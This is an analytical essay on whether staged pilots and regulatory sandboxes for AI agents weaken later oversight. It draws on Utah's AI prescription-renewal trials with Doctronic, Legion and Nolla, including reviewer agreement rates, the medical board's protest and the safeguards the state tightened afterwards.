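# Do staged pilots of AI agents weaken later oversight?

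## What pilots are for and which parts of oversight they might weaken

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as renewing a prescription or running code, to achieve a goal, rather than only answering questions. Governments and companies often introduce agents through a staged pilot, a limited deployment that they plan to expand in steps, with each step depending on the results of the previous one. The first step might cover a few hundred cases, with a person checking every one. Later steps cover more cases with fewer checks.

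If the law forbids what an agent would do, the pilot needs a regulator's help. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator lets chosen firms test a product on real users under supervision. It often comes with a waiver, the regulator's temporary promise not to apply or enforce a stated rule against a participant. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first sandbox, for financial technology, in 2015. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* reports more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology worldwide by February 2025. Tests last from three months to two years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*.

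Suppose a state lets only licensed clinicians renew prescriptions, and a company has an AI agent that could do it. The regulator promises not to enforce the rule against the company for twelve months, after which this permission lapses unless someone decides to extend it. A doctor approves each of the first 250 renewals before it reaches the pharmacy. If those go well, the doctor reviews renewals only after they reach the pharmacy, and later reviews only a sample of them. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals works roughly this way.

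People disagree about how a staged pilot affects the regulator. The learning claim is that a pilot strengthens later oversight by producing evidence, skill and better rules. The erosion claim is that it leaves later oversight weaker than it would have been without the pilot. Both can be true of the same pilot, because "oversight" covers several things, and a pilot may strengthen some of them while weakening others.

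### The five parts of oversight capacity

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the legal scholar Edward Parson, divides the capacity to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. For AI agents, a slightly different division into five parts is more useful because a loss in each part looks different.

- Legal power is what the regulator may lawfully demand, forbid or withdraw. A waiver that turns permanent is a loss here, as is a new statute that removes the authority to suspend. A waiver that expires on schedule is not, since the old rule comes back into force.
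- Information is what overseers can find out about the agent's conduct. They lose some if the duty to report errors ends with the pilot while the agent carries on.
- Attention and skill belong to the people who check the work. The loss may be a doctor who approves renewals without reading them, or one who has done so few that a bad one no longer stands out.
- Willingness is readiness to act on bad news. It has fallen if officials let pass a breach that would have made them halt the trial in its first month.
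- The ability to stop is practical. It has gone when the clinic has let go of the staff who used to handle renewals, so that switching off the agent would leave patients without their medicine.

A regulator can keep its full powers on paper yet be reluctant to use them. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Hilary Allen, a law professor and long-standing critic of sandboxes, draws on Douglas Sarro's study of Canadian securities regulators and crypto trading platforms. The regulators had the legal authority to stop the firms from operating, but Sarro suggests that using it might have undermined their efforts to look friendly to innovation.

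A staged pilot is meant to let the doctor move from reviewing every routine refill to reviewing a sample if the evidence shows that the agent handles them well. The doctor can then look more closely at difficult cases. Reducing checks weakens oversight when the evidence doesn't support the reduction, or when nobody could restore the checks if problems arose.

### How a pilot could weaken oversight

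The claim that pilots erode oversight covers several mechanisms, the best known of which is the normalization of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, coined the term for the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety standards as acceptable. *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (Schneier, 2016) applies the idea to computer security. People notice a flaw and apply a fix that they believe in. They class whatever remains of the flaw as an acceptable risk and keep monitoring it. When the flaw recurs and nothing bad follows, they soon treat the recurrences as evidence that it is harmless.

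The deviance would be a gradual drift from the waiver's conditions, not the waiver itself, which the regulator grants openly and for stated reasons. For example, a plan might require a doctor to read every renewal before it goes out. In one busy week, thirty go out unread and no patient is harmed. The next month, sixty go out unread.

Habituation is a simpler process, in which a person responds less and less to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. It can happen to someone working alone. A reviewer who has seen 400 sound renewals will probably give the next one less thought. A better agent makes this worse, because it makes fewer of the errors that would keep a reviewer alert.

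Scope growth is the spread of a permission from the cases first approved to riskier or more numerous ones. For example, an agent allowed to refill blood-pressure tablets may later be allowed to refill sedatives, and then to change doses. Each extension looks modest beside the last one, and people accept good results on easy cases in place of evidence about hard ones. Widening is part of the plan in any staged pilot, but it erodes oversight when the results don't yet support the wider permission.

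Pilots can also weaken oversight by making people dependent on the technology. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be anticipated, concrete, immediate and private, whereas its harms tend to be unanticipated, diffuse, delayed and collective. Regulators therefore often act after economic and political interests have already formed around a technology. A pilot creates such interests on a small scale, including patients who like the service, a firm that has raised money on it and a clinic that has rearranged its staff. Stopping the pilot then means imposing a visible loss on people who can complain about it, to prevent a harm that may not have happened yet.

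The last mechanism is closeness between a regulator and the firm it regulates. Allen describes "cognitive capture", in which officials who get most of their information from an industry come to share its views. Allen argues that sandboxes intensify this because the agency has picked a particular firm to nurture and bears some responsibility for its success. The regulator risks becoming a "cheerleader", and may grow reluctant to share what it learns with other agencies that are running trials of rival firms.

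Each mechanism is plausible, but habituation and the normalization of deviance have little to do with pilots as such. Both need only repetition, which a full launch supplies faster than a trial does. If reviewers stop reading after 400 cases, they will reach that point sooner in a national roll-out. Closeness is more specific to pilots, at least to those run as sandboxes, and so is the kind of scope growth in which a permission granted for one purpose becomes a precedent for another. A pilot creates less dependence than a full launch would, but more than a ban. The erosion claim therefore has to explain how the trial got people used to something they would otherwise have resisted.

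### How a pilot could strengthen it

The learning claim starts from a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the bad ones show, the technology is so much part of the economy that controlling it is very hard, expensive and slow. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". In one of the examples, a government in 1908 could have altered the car's design and use with little trouble, but had no way of knowing about smog.

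A staged pilot is an attempt to solve this problem by learning some of what would otherwise emerge only later, while changes are still easy to make. A few hundred real cases reveal problems that no one foresaw, and the user base is still small enough for the regulator to change the terms or end the pilot. On this view, a pilot strengthens several parts of oversight. Officials gain records of real use and practice in reading them, and they may discover which legal powers they lack.

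Some evidence supports this. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Utah's AI office spent the first half-year of its sandbox programme on mental health, and that this work led to a state law on mental-health chatbots. The state therefore gained legal power quickly. In France, the data-protection authority worked with the public employment service on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. This work produced recommendations for filters on sensitive terms and for standard prompts that steer users towards entering little personal data. According to the OECD, a Singapore pilot that paired 17 companies deploying AI with 16 specialist testers revealed that one chatbot behaved safely in English but leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin.

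Two of these three examples are weaker support than they seem, because neither result obviously depended on suspending a rule. Specialist testers found the Mandarin leak, and the French recommendations came from a regulator's advice on how to comply with the law. Allen likewise argues that regulators can learn a great deal by talking to firms, without first loosening the rules. Allen adds that sandboxes give a skewed sample because firms apply to join, so a regulator learns nothing there about companies that built their products to comply from the start, or about those that insist the law does not cover them. Regulators also have to turn what they learn into better rules, which the OECD concedes is hard even for South Korea, despite its long experience of regulatory experiments.

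AI companies make a broader version of the same argument for their own releases. In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and "to put regulation in place" while the stakes are relatively low, and avoids giving the world only one chance to get things right. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment. Its later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains that if AI advances continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If AI instead advanced in one great jump, it would be prudent to treat today's systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it first held back GPT-2. OpenAI also told a US government agency that laboratory tests are not enough, because researchers cannot predict every way in which people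 will use or abuse a product.

OpenAI states some of the argument's conditions. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and has said that it would change course if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Robert Trager told Fortune (2025) that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, noted that the argument does not support research at full speed, because society adjusts to a weaker system only if developers leave it time. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's frontier-model launches, resigned and said that "the time for trial and error is over". He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation,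 according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson's comparison is useful because Parson counts nuclear power and aviation among the successes of risk control. They show that Collingridge's dilemma is a tension rather than an absolute rule. Their engineers built in several layers of redundancy, a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems, and those organisations learned from minor failures before major ones occurred. This learning from operation took place under heavy precaution. Parson places "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and AI agents seem to belong there. A pilot restricted to one task in one state makes an agent less diffuse for a while,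 which may be the best argument for pilots.

The two versions of the learning claim differ in how well evidence carries over. A well-run staged pilot adds cases while the system stays the same, so evidence carries over much better than in iterative deployment, where each new model is also more capable than the last.

### What a quiet pilot can prove

If a pilot of n cases ends without a harmful event, the regulator can calculate an upper bound on p, the chance of such an event in each case. Assume that p is the same for every case and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful events in n cases is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, because with any higher p, a pilot would finish without a harmful event less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p)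 is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. It works for samples larger than 30. A hundred clean cases are consistent with a harm rate as high as 3%, and 250 clean cases with a rate as high as 1.2%. If the agent then handled 100,000 renewals a year, a rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 harmful ones, which the pilot of 250 would not have ruled out. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the regulator would need 30,000 clean cases.

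The true rate may be far below this upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using other knowledge of the risk as well, and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. A regulator who already has good data on how the agent performs on past prescriptions should use them alongside the results of a small live trial.

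But in practice the upper bound on the harm rate after a clean run is often higher than 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it covered and for how long. If a pilot's monitors would notice only half of the harmful renewals, 250 clean cases count as only 125, and the bound doubles to 2.4%. A three-month trial will miss harms that take a year to appear. The bound is also higher for small groups of patients. If 50 of the 250 patients are over 75, the bound for them is 6%.

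Software errors tend to cluster. One faulty table of drug interactions could cause errors in fifty prescription renewals in an afternoon, so 250 cases may amount to far fewer independent ones. Vendors also update their products, and cases counted under one model are weak evidence about its replacement.

The human check causes the most trouble. While a doctor approves every renewal in advance, a clean record reflects the work of both the agent and the doctor. It doesn't show what the agent would do alone, which the next stage will depend on. The useful number at that point is how often the doctor stepped in. A regulator learns much more from a pilot with no harm and twelve corrections than from one with no harm that didn't record corrections.

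A pilot without incidents therefore provides modest evidence of safety, but it may greatly affect the people involved. After 250 uneventful cases, a reviewer could well become less vigilant, even though that many cases cannot rule out a harm that affects one patient in a hundred.

### Compared with what?

Both claims compare the pilot with what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. The answer depends heavily on the alternative assumed. If the state would otherwise have kept its ban on AI renewals, the pilot would count as a relaxation and would have caused any dependence that followed. If the company would otherwise have launched in a legal grey area, the pilot would have given officials records and an off switch they would have lacked without it.

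Whether a staged release looks like a gain or a loss for oversight depends on the baseline. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). This gave the government more control than it had over OpenAI's previous rollouts, but it would look like a concession compared with a rule requiring independent review before any such model is released. The executive order behind the arrangement asked only for voluntary co-operation.

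Instead of running a pilot, a regulator can advise firms without waiving any rules. Allen cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. If so, the case for pilots as a way to learn depends on showing that they teach more than talking with firms does.

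The choice of cases can also bias the evidence. Cases are often well known because they ended badly. After a disaster, investigators read years of memos and find the small departures from procedure that everyone had come to accept. Nobody reads the memos of organisations that tolerated similar departures without an accident, or that noticed the drift and corrected it, so a collection of disasters will make normalization look almost inevitable. The choice of cases can also make weakened oversight look rarer than it is, because a trial that quietly weakened its regulator without hurting anyone may not have led to an inquiry, and its sponsors will have reported it as a success.

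Finally, a government eager to attract technology firms is more likely to open a sandbox, and also more likely to cut inspectors or relax enforcement for unrelated reasons. Oversight would then weaken after the pilot, but the pilot would not be the cause. The existing statistics are little help here, because the empirical studies that Allen reviews measure whether firms in sandboxes raised money, survived and filed patents, not what happened to regulation more widely. This gap weakens the case for sandboxes, but it also leaves the claim that they erode oversight short of systematic evidence. Researchers therefore have to examine particular cases for signs that the pilot caused the change, such as an extension granted without new results, a reviewer making fewer corrections while the agent's error rate holds steady, or an official giving the cost of stopping as the reason not to stop.

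## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah was the first US state to approve an AI agent for renewing prescriptions. It has published an unusual amount of the paperwork, including the contract, a protest from its medical board and the changes that followed. These documents show which parts of oversight weakened or strengthened, and roughly when.

The trial's legal basis is SB 149, a 2024 Utah law that created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce and gave it a regulatory sandbox to run. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), which legislators amended in 2026, the office may let a company use AI in a way that a law or rule would otherwise prevent. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must agree, and the company must show that the potential benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, which is a low bar.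 Once a trial begins, the office must audit the company regularly and may end the trial at any time for any reason. The first term lasts no more than twelve months, and the office may grant up to two one-year extensions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three objectives for the office: to observe and learn, to protect the public and to foster innovation. Combining these objectives leaves the office open to the closeness between regulator and firm that Allen warned about. Its director, Zach Boyd, saw being part of a commerce department as an advantage. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, he called the lines around who does what in medicine "kind of sacred" but said the department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

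### What the state agreed not to enforce

Doctronic, a company that runs a free AI health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39, proposed the trial. Its contract, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 despite its title. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

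A patient who wants a renewal opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the label of the current prescription. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and hands the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, a doctor takes over. The system is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

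The contract covers about 190 drugs. Many are mild, such as antacids, allergy tablets and vitamins. But the original list also included blood thinners, antidepressants, steroids and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat.

The state's Division of Professional Licensing promised that for twelve months it would not treat these renewals as unlicensed practice or enforce parts of the telehealth rules against Doctronic. Under the same waiver, the Division will not take action for unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic doctor whose only role in the AI's renewals is to have their name on them, with no patient contact. The office now tells the public that the licensing standards for clinicians in its pilots are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that clause. Patients kept their right to sue.

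### Three phases, in several versions

The contract sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month.

In contrast, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both described prior review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed contract has no such rule, but the state later adopted one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval.

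This change probably strengthened the trial more than any other the state made after launch. Suppose that 40 of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners and none had caused harm. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the harm rate for blood thinners would have been 7.5%. With 250 renewals in the group, it falls to 1.2%. Doctronic's drug list has at least nine classes, from heart drugs to eye drops. If the state's groups follow those classes, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 renewals in advance, nine times as many as before, for the whole list to reach phase two.

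Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample of renewals in that phase, but under the contract, doctors check every renewal. The contract is the more reliable source unless the parties have changed this clause too.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, such as the rate at which doctors agree with the AI, but gives no figure that the company must reach. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy could refuse to let the company advance, but it had not committed to refusing at any particular level of error. It did set required agreement rates in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews only psychiatric medicines. According to the office, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next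 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review each recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that for the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. For 97% of recommendations, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate.

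These percentages have different denominators, so they are easier to compare as counts out of 1,000 requests. The AI recommends renewal in 720 of them. The first doctor accepts about 655 of those and questions the other 65. The second doctor accepts about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither doctor would approve on the information the AI had gathered. The AI refers the remaining 280 requests to a doctor. Reviewers agree with about 193 of these referrals, or 69%, and consider the other 87 too cautious.

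If the AI had been working alone, all 720 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy, including the 22 (about 3%) that neither doctor would approve. At 100,000 requests a year, there would be nearly 2,200 such renewals. Most would probably do no harm, since a doctor who asks for a blood test hasn't found that the drug is dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in an earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had graded its disagreements with doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

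The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor read only the recommendations that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. A second reader would probably also have questioned some of the 655 recommendations that the first doctor accepted. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and gave the 97% figure without the 91%.

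Boyd's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the AI office prepared for the state's medical board, states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't establish that. In the disputed cases, the two doctors agreed with each other only about a third of the time. A proper comparison would require two doctors to judge the same random sample of renewals without seeing each other's answers.

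The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. Even if they were honest, they may have shared the company's idea of how much information is enough. The office has since started an independent review, but until its results are out, the 91% is the company's assessment of its own product. The figure is also imprecise because the sample was small. Even if it came from 250 recommendations, the true rate could be from about 87% to 94%.

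Doctronic would have failed the test that the state later set for Legion, which allows only four disagreements in 250 decisions. At 91% agreement, Doctronic would have had about 22, and at 97%, seven or eight. The two companies' figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the limit, which Doctronic's contract did not specify.

About three months after the service went live, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. By the 3/n rule, even 720 renewals without a serious incident would rule out only rates above about 0.4%. A doctor had also approved every one of those renewals, so the disagreement rates are much more useful than the lack of reported incidents, and the state deserves credit for requiring and publishing them. Without the pilot, the state would have had no figures on how this system handles real patients in Utah.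 The learning claim therefore has good support here as far as information is concerned.

The same results also created pressure to loosen the system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in light of the overcautious referrals. The office wrote that it welcomed overcaution and wasn't rushing to reduce it. But a needless referral annoys a patient immediately, while a renewal that should have waited for a blood test may cause no visible trouble for months. A company that adjusts its system in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it approve more renewals.

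### The Medical Licensing Board's protest

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, made up mostly of doctors and physician assistants, advises the Division of Professional Licensing. Nobody told the Board about the pilot until it was live. Yet in its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic promised to share its results with the state medical board and described the trial as a chance for that board to learn.

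Boyd attended the Board's March 2026 meeting. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that several members objected that the company was refilling prescriptions without seeing patients, which they called practising medicine without a licence. Some worried about particular drugs on the list. The chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

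On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office to recommend that it suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of its fourteen members signed the letter. They argued that every refill calls for a clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They wrongly dated the agreement to 6 January, the day of the public announcement, which was more than ten weeks after the parties signed it.

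The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the head of the licensing division, answered that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal in advance. They wrote that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that it included many of the changes those reviewers suggested. They also pointed out that the Board's role was advisory and, in a footnote, admonished its members for making recommendations outside a public meeting. The department told KUER that the Board's concerns seemed to rest on misperceptions and that the law had not required anyone to consult the Board.

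The reply was right about phase one. A patient whose renewal a doctor has checked is in little more danger than one whose own clinic approves refills in a batch. But the Board was also objecting to the whole plan, under which doctors would later stop checking renewals in advance. Boyd and Steinagel wrote that the office could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks, but those benchmarks had no figures attached, so nobody outside the office could tell what would count as missing them.

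In this episode, the state failed to use expertise it already had. The pilot led to the failure, but the deeper cause was the 2024 law, which requires the office to consult the relevant agencies. The licensing division's signature met that requirement, and the Board had no power to insist on more. An ordinary change to the licensing rules might well have given the Board an earlier say.

The Board discussed the subject again on 18 June, hearing from Boyd, academics and the national federation of state medical boards, whose guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician and doesn't yet cover AI that acts alone. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), James Sutton, a physician assistant who had signed the April letter, reminded colleagues of their duty to the public and said the focus had begun as "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this".

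Of the evidence on record, Sutton's remark comes closest to directly supporting the erosion claim. Once a service is running, officials discuss how to improve it and stop considering whether to have it. By June the Board itself was discussing whether to form a working group, though two months earlier most of its members had wanted the programme suspended. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a slide deck proposing such a group, listed the lack of a clear boundary between pilots, deployment and experimentation among the regulatory gaps. But Sutton was describing how the project started. The office was already considering "how" before the first patient arrived, because its sandbox exists to answer such questions.

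### What the state tightened

The protest did change the pilot. On 6 May, about two weeks after the refusal, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which dealt with several of the critics' points.

One problem was that the AI can't see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts holds prescriptions, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes. The office considered leaving things alone, and it considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or else arrange a free video visit with a doctor. It chose a middle option, requiring the company only to recommend those steps and to record the reasons of patients who declined.

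The office argued that ordinary care often falls short of the stricter standard. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they can't see, busy clinics approve refills in batches, and a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The office also argued that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. It cited one estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

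This argument has some force, but it uses the laxer habits of existing practice as the standard for a system that could handle far more cases than any clinic. Even by the memo's account, a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers.

The second argument was that a full record would add little safety because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But later in the same memo, the office proposed that patients taking any of three blood thinners should have current laboratory results on file, and that those taking the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Evidently the list did include drugs for which test results matter.

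The memo's proposals for particular drugs were stricter. Patients on blood thinners would answer set questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also see a doctor at around day 90. People on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit at day 60 and every three months after that. The memo also proposed taking flecainide off the list. The office later confirmed that it had removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in a headache remedy on the original list.

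The office traced these drug concerns to public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. Its own expert reviewers had removed several drugs from the list before launch but had left flecainide on it. The Board, which the office had not consulted, thus helped to find a fault that those reviewers had missed. This supports the learning claim, since the pilot prompted the criticism while doctors were still checking every renewal. It also reflects poorly on how the state ran the pilot, because the Board could have reviewed the same list in October 2025.

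The office also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which declared that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The contract preserved patients' legal remedies, but a court might have had to decide whether the terms limited them. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. It now reports that its contracts bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Doctronic's terms were public, so a lawyer could have found these clauses before the first patient signed up.

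The state set up a joint working group with the Board and asked outsiders to check Doctronic's figures. Third-party evaluators approved by the office will now vet new proposals too. In the June slides, Boyd asked for the Board's help with about 40 of these proposals. The office needed outside help because there were so many, and if it accepts a large share of them, its small staff may have to spread their attention thinly.

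### Federal law and the question of blame

Utah can waive only its own rules. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor at the University of Utah who co-wrote a journal article on the programme, told KUER that Doctronic's system meets the federal definition of a medical device. He argued that neither of the usual checks is protecting patients, because the FDA is holding back and the state is waiving its own rules. He wanted the programme suspended and redesigned, partly because the state would learn little from poor data.

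Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised similar questions about a later Utah pilot in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). She asked whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needs FDA review before use and whether it got that review. She also asked whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe the drug.

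The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that its agreements affect only state law and don't interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction. This is correct, and the contract requires Doctronic to obtain any federal permits it needs. But that leaves Doctronic to answer Gerke's questions, and it has the most to gain from a convenient answer. The pilot also made the FDA's reluctance matter more, though it didn't cause that reluctance, which Aaron described as a hands-off approach to AI in general. Utah's licensing rules had been the one barrier between patients and an unreviewed AI prescriber, and the waiver removed it.

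Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, criticised the pilot on two other grounds in a commentary that TechTarget summarises. The first was that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't settled the matter, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. The state responds that every renewal goes out under a human doctor's licence, and that companies must carry insurance or insure themselves. This improves an injured patient's chances of being compensated, but it is less reassuring about the doctor, who may never have looked at the renewal and whom the Division has promised not to discipline for it.

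Mello's second concern was "scope creep", meaning that a vendor may change its tool significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. This is narrower than scope growth, but may be the more serious problem for AI. Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes to train its system further, and the contract does not require a retrained system to return to phase one. The office could demand another review, since it may require new safeguards at any time, but it would first have to recognise that the system had changed enough to need one.

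### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah announced new clinical pilots and outside evaluators together on 5 October 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic-floor exercise and care plans for women. Neither had begun by 8 October. A third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI may diagnose acne and issue a first prescription for it. All three could eventually provide care without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

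| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals, about 190 drugs | Renewals, psychiatric drugs only | First prescriptions and refills, acne creams and gels |
| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the 2025 contract | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |
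| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | Regular sample |

Nolla's patient figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology, and its pass mark comes from the state. A "hard stop" is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to refuse the case or hand it over. The state requires two independent doctors to approve each early prescription and expects "hundreds of cases" before Nolla advances, whereas ASCO describes one doctor and 100 patients.

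On its face, this is scope growth. In April, Boyd and Steinagel reassured the Board that Doctronic's AI could not start a new prescription. Less than six months later, the office let another company's AI start new prescriptions. Doctronic's five-month results can't have justified the step, because they don't measure how well an AI decides whether a patient needs a drug in the first place.

The reviews also cover fewer cases, so a first phase without harm would be weaker evidence of safety. The 95% pass mark is lower than the one Legion must meet to renew an antidepressant that a doctor has already chosen.

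But the risk to each patient is lower. Nolla may choose only among approved creams and gels. It may not treat children, severe acne or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and it may not prescribe the acne drug isotretinoin (Accutane). A wrong decision about an acne cream will usually do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner. The company also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of Nolla's recommendations in real cases. So the office allowed a riskier kind of decision but limited it to safer drugs. That expansion is easier to defend than adding opioids to Doctronic's list would have been.

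Oversight of this third company is better in several ways than oversight of the first. The new agreement has a pass mark. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and such an event halts autonomous prescribing and brings back full review by doctors. Proposals now go to the Board's working group before approval, and Nolla says it worked with the Board before launch. The Board's members still can't veto anything, and consulting them doesn't mean they agreed, but they learned of this plan while it could still be changed.

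Utah would quite possibly have allowed an AI to prescribe acne cream without Doctronic's pilot. The 2024 law opened the sandbox to any industry, and the office chose renewals as its first clinical use because the task was narrow. The expansion looks more like the programme's original intention than a drift away from it. The Doctronic pilot clearly contributed a template and a public argument over its defects, and the later contracts are stricter as a result.

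### The end date

Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in phase one, with a doctor reading every renewal. The state office could therefore have stopped the service without leaving patients to an untested alternative, and the contract let it do so without giving a reason.

Stopping the pilot will get harder if the service succeeds. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, described repeat use as "off the charts" and hoped to add more drugs once the system had proved safe. The office most wants to reach patients without a regular doctor, who may come to rely on the AI because they have no such doctor to go back to for refills. The benefits remain uncertain, since at three months the office had no robust evidence of any and planned to measure most of them in later phases.

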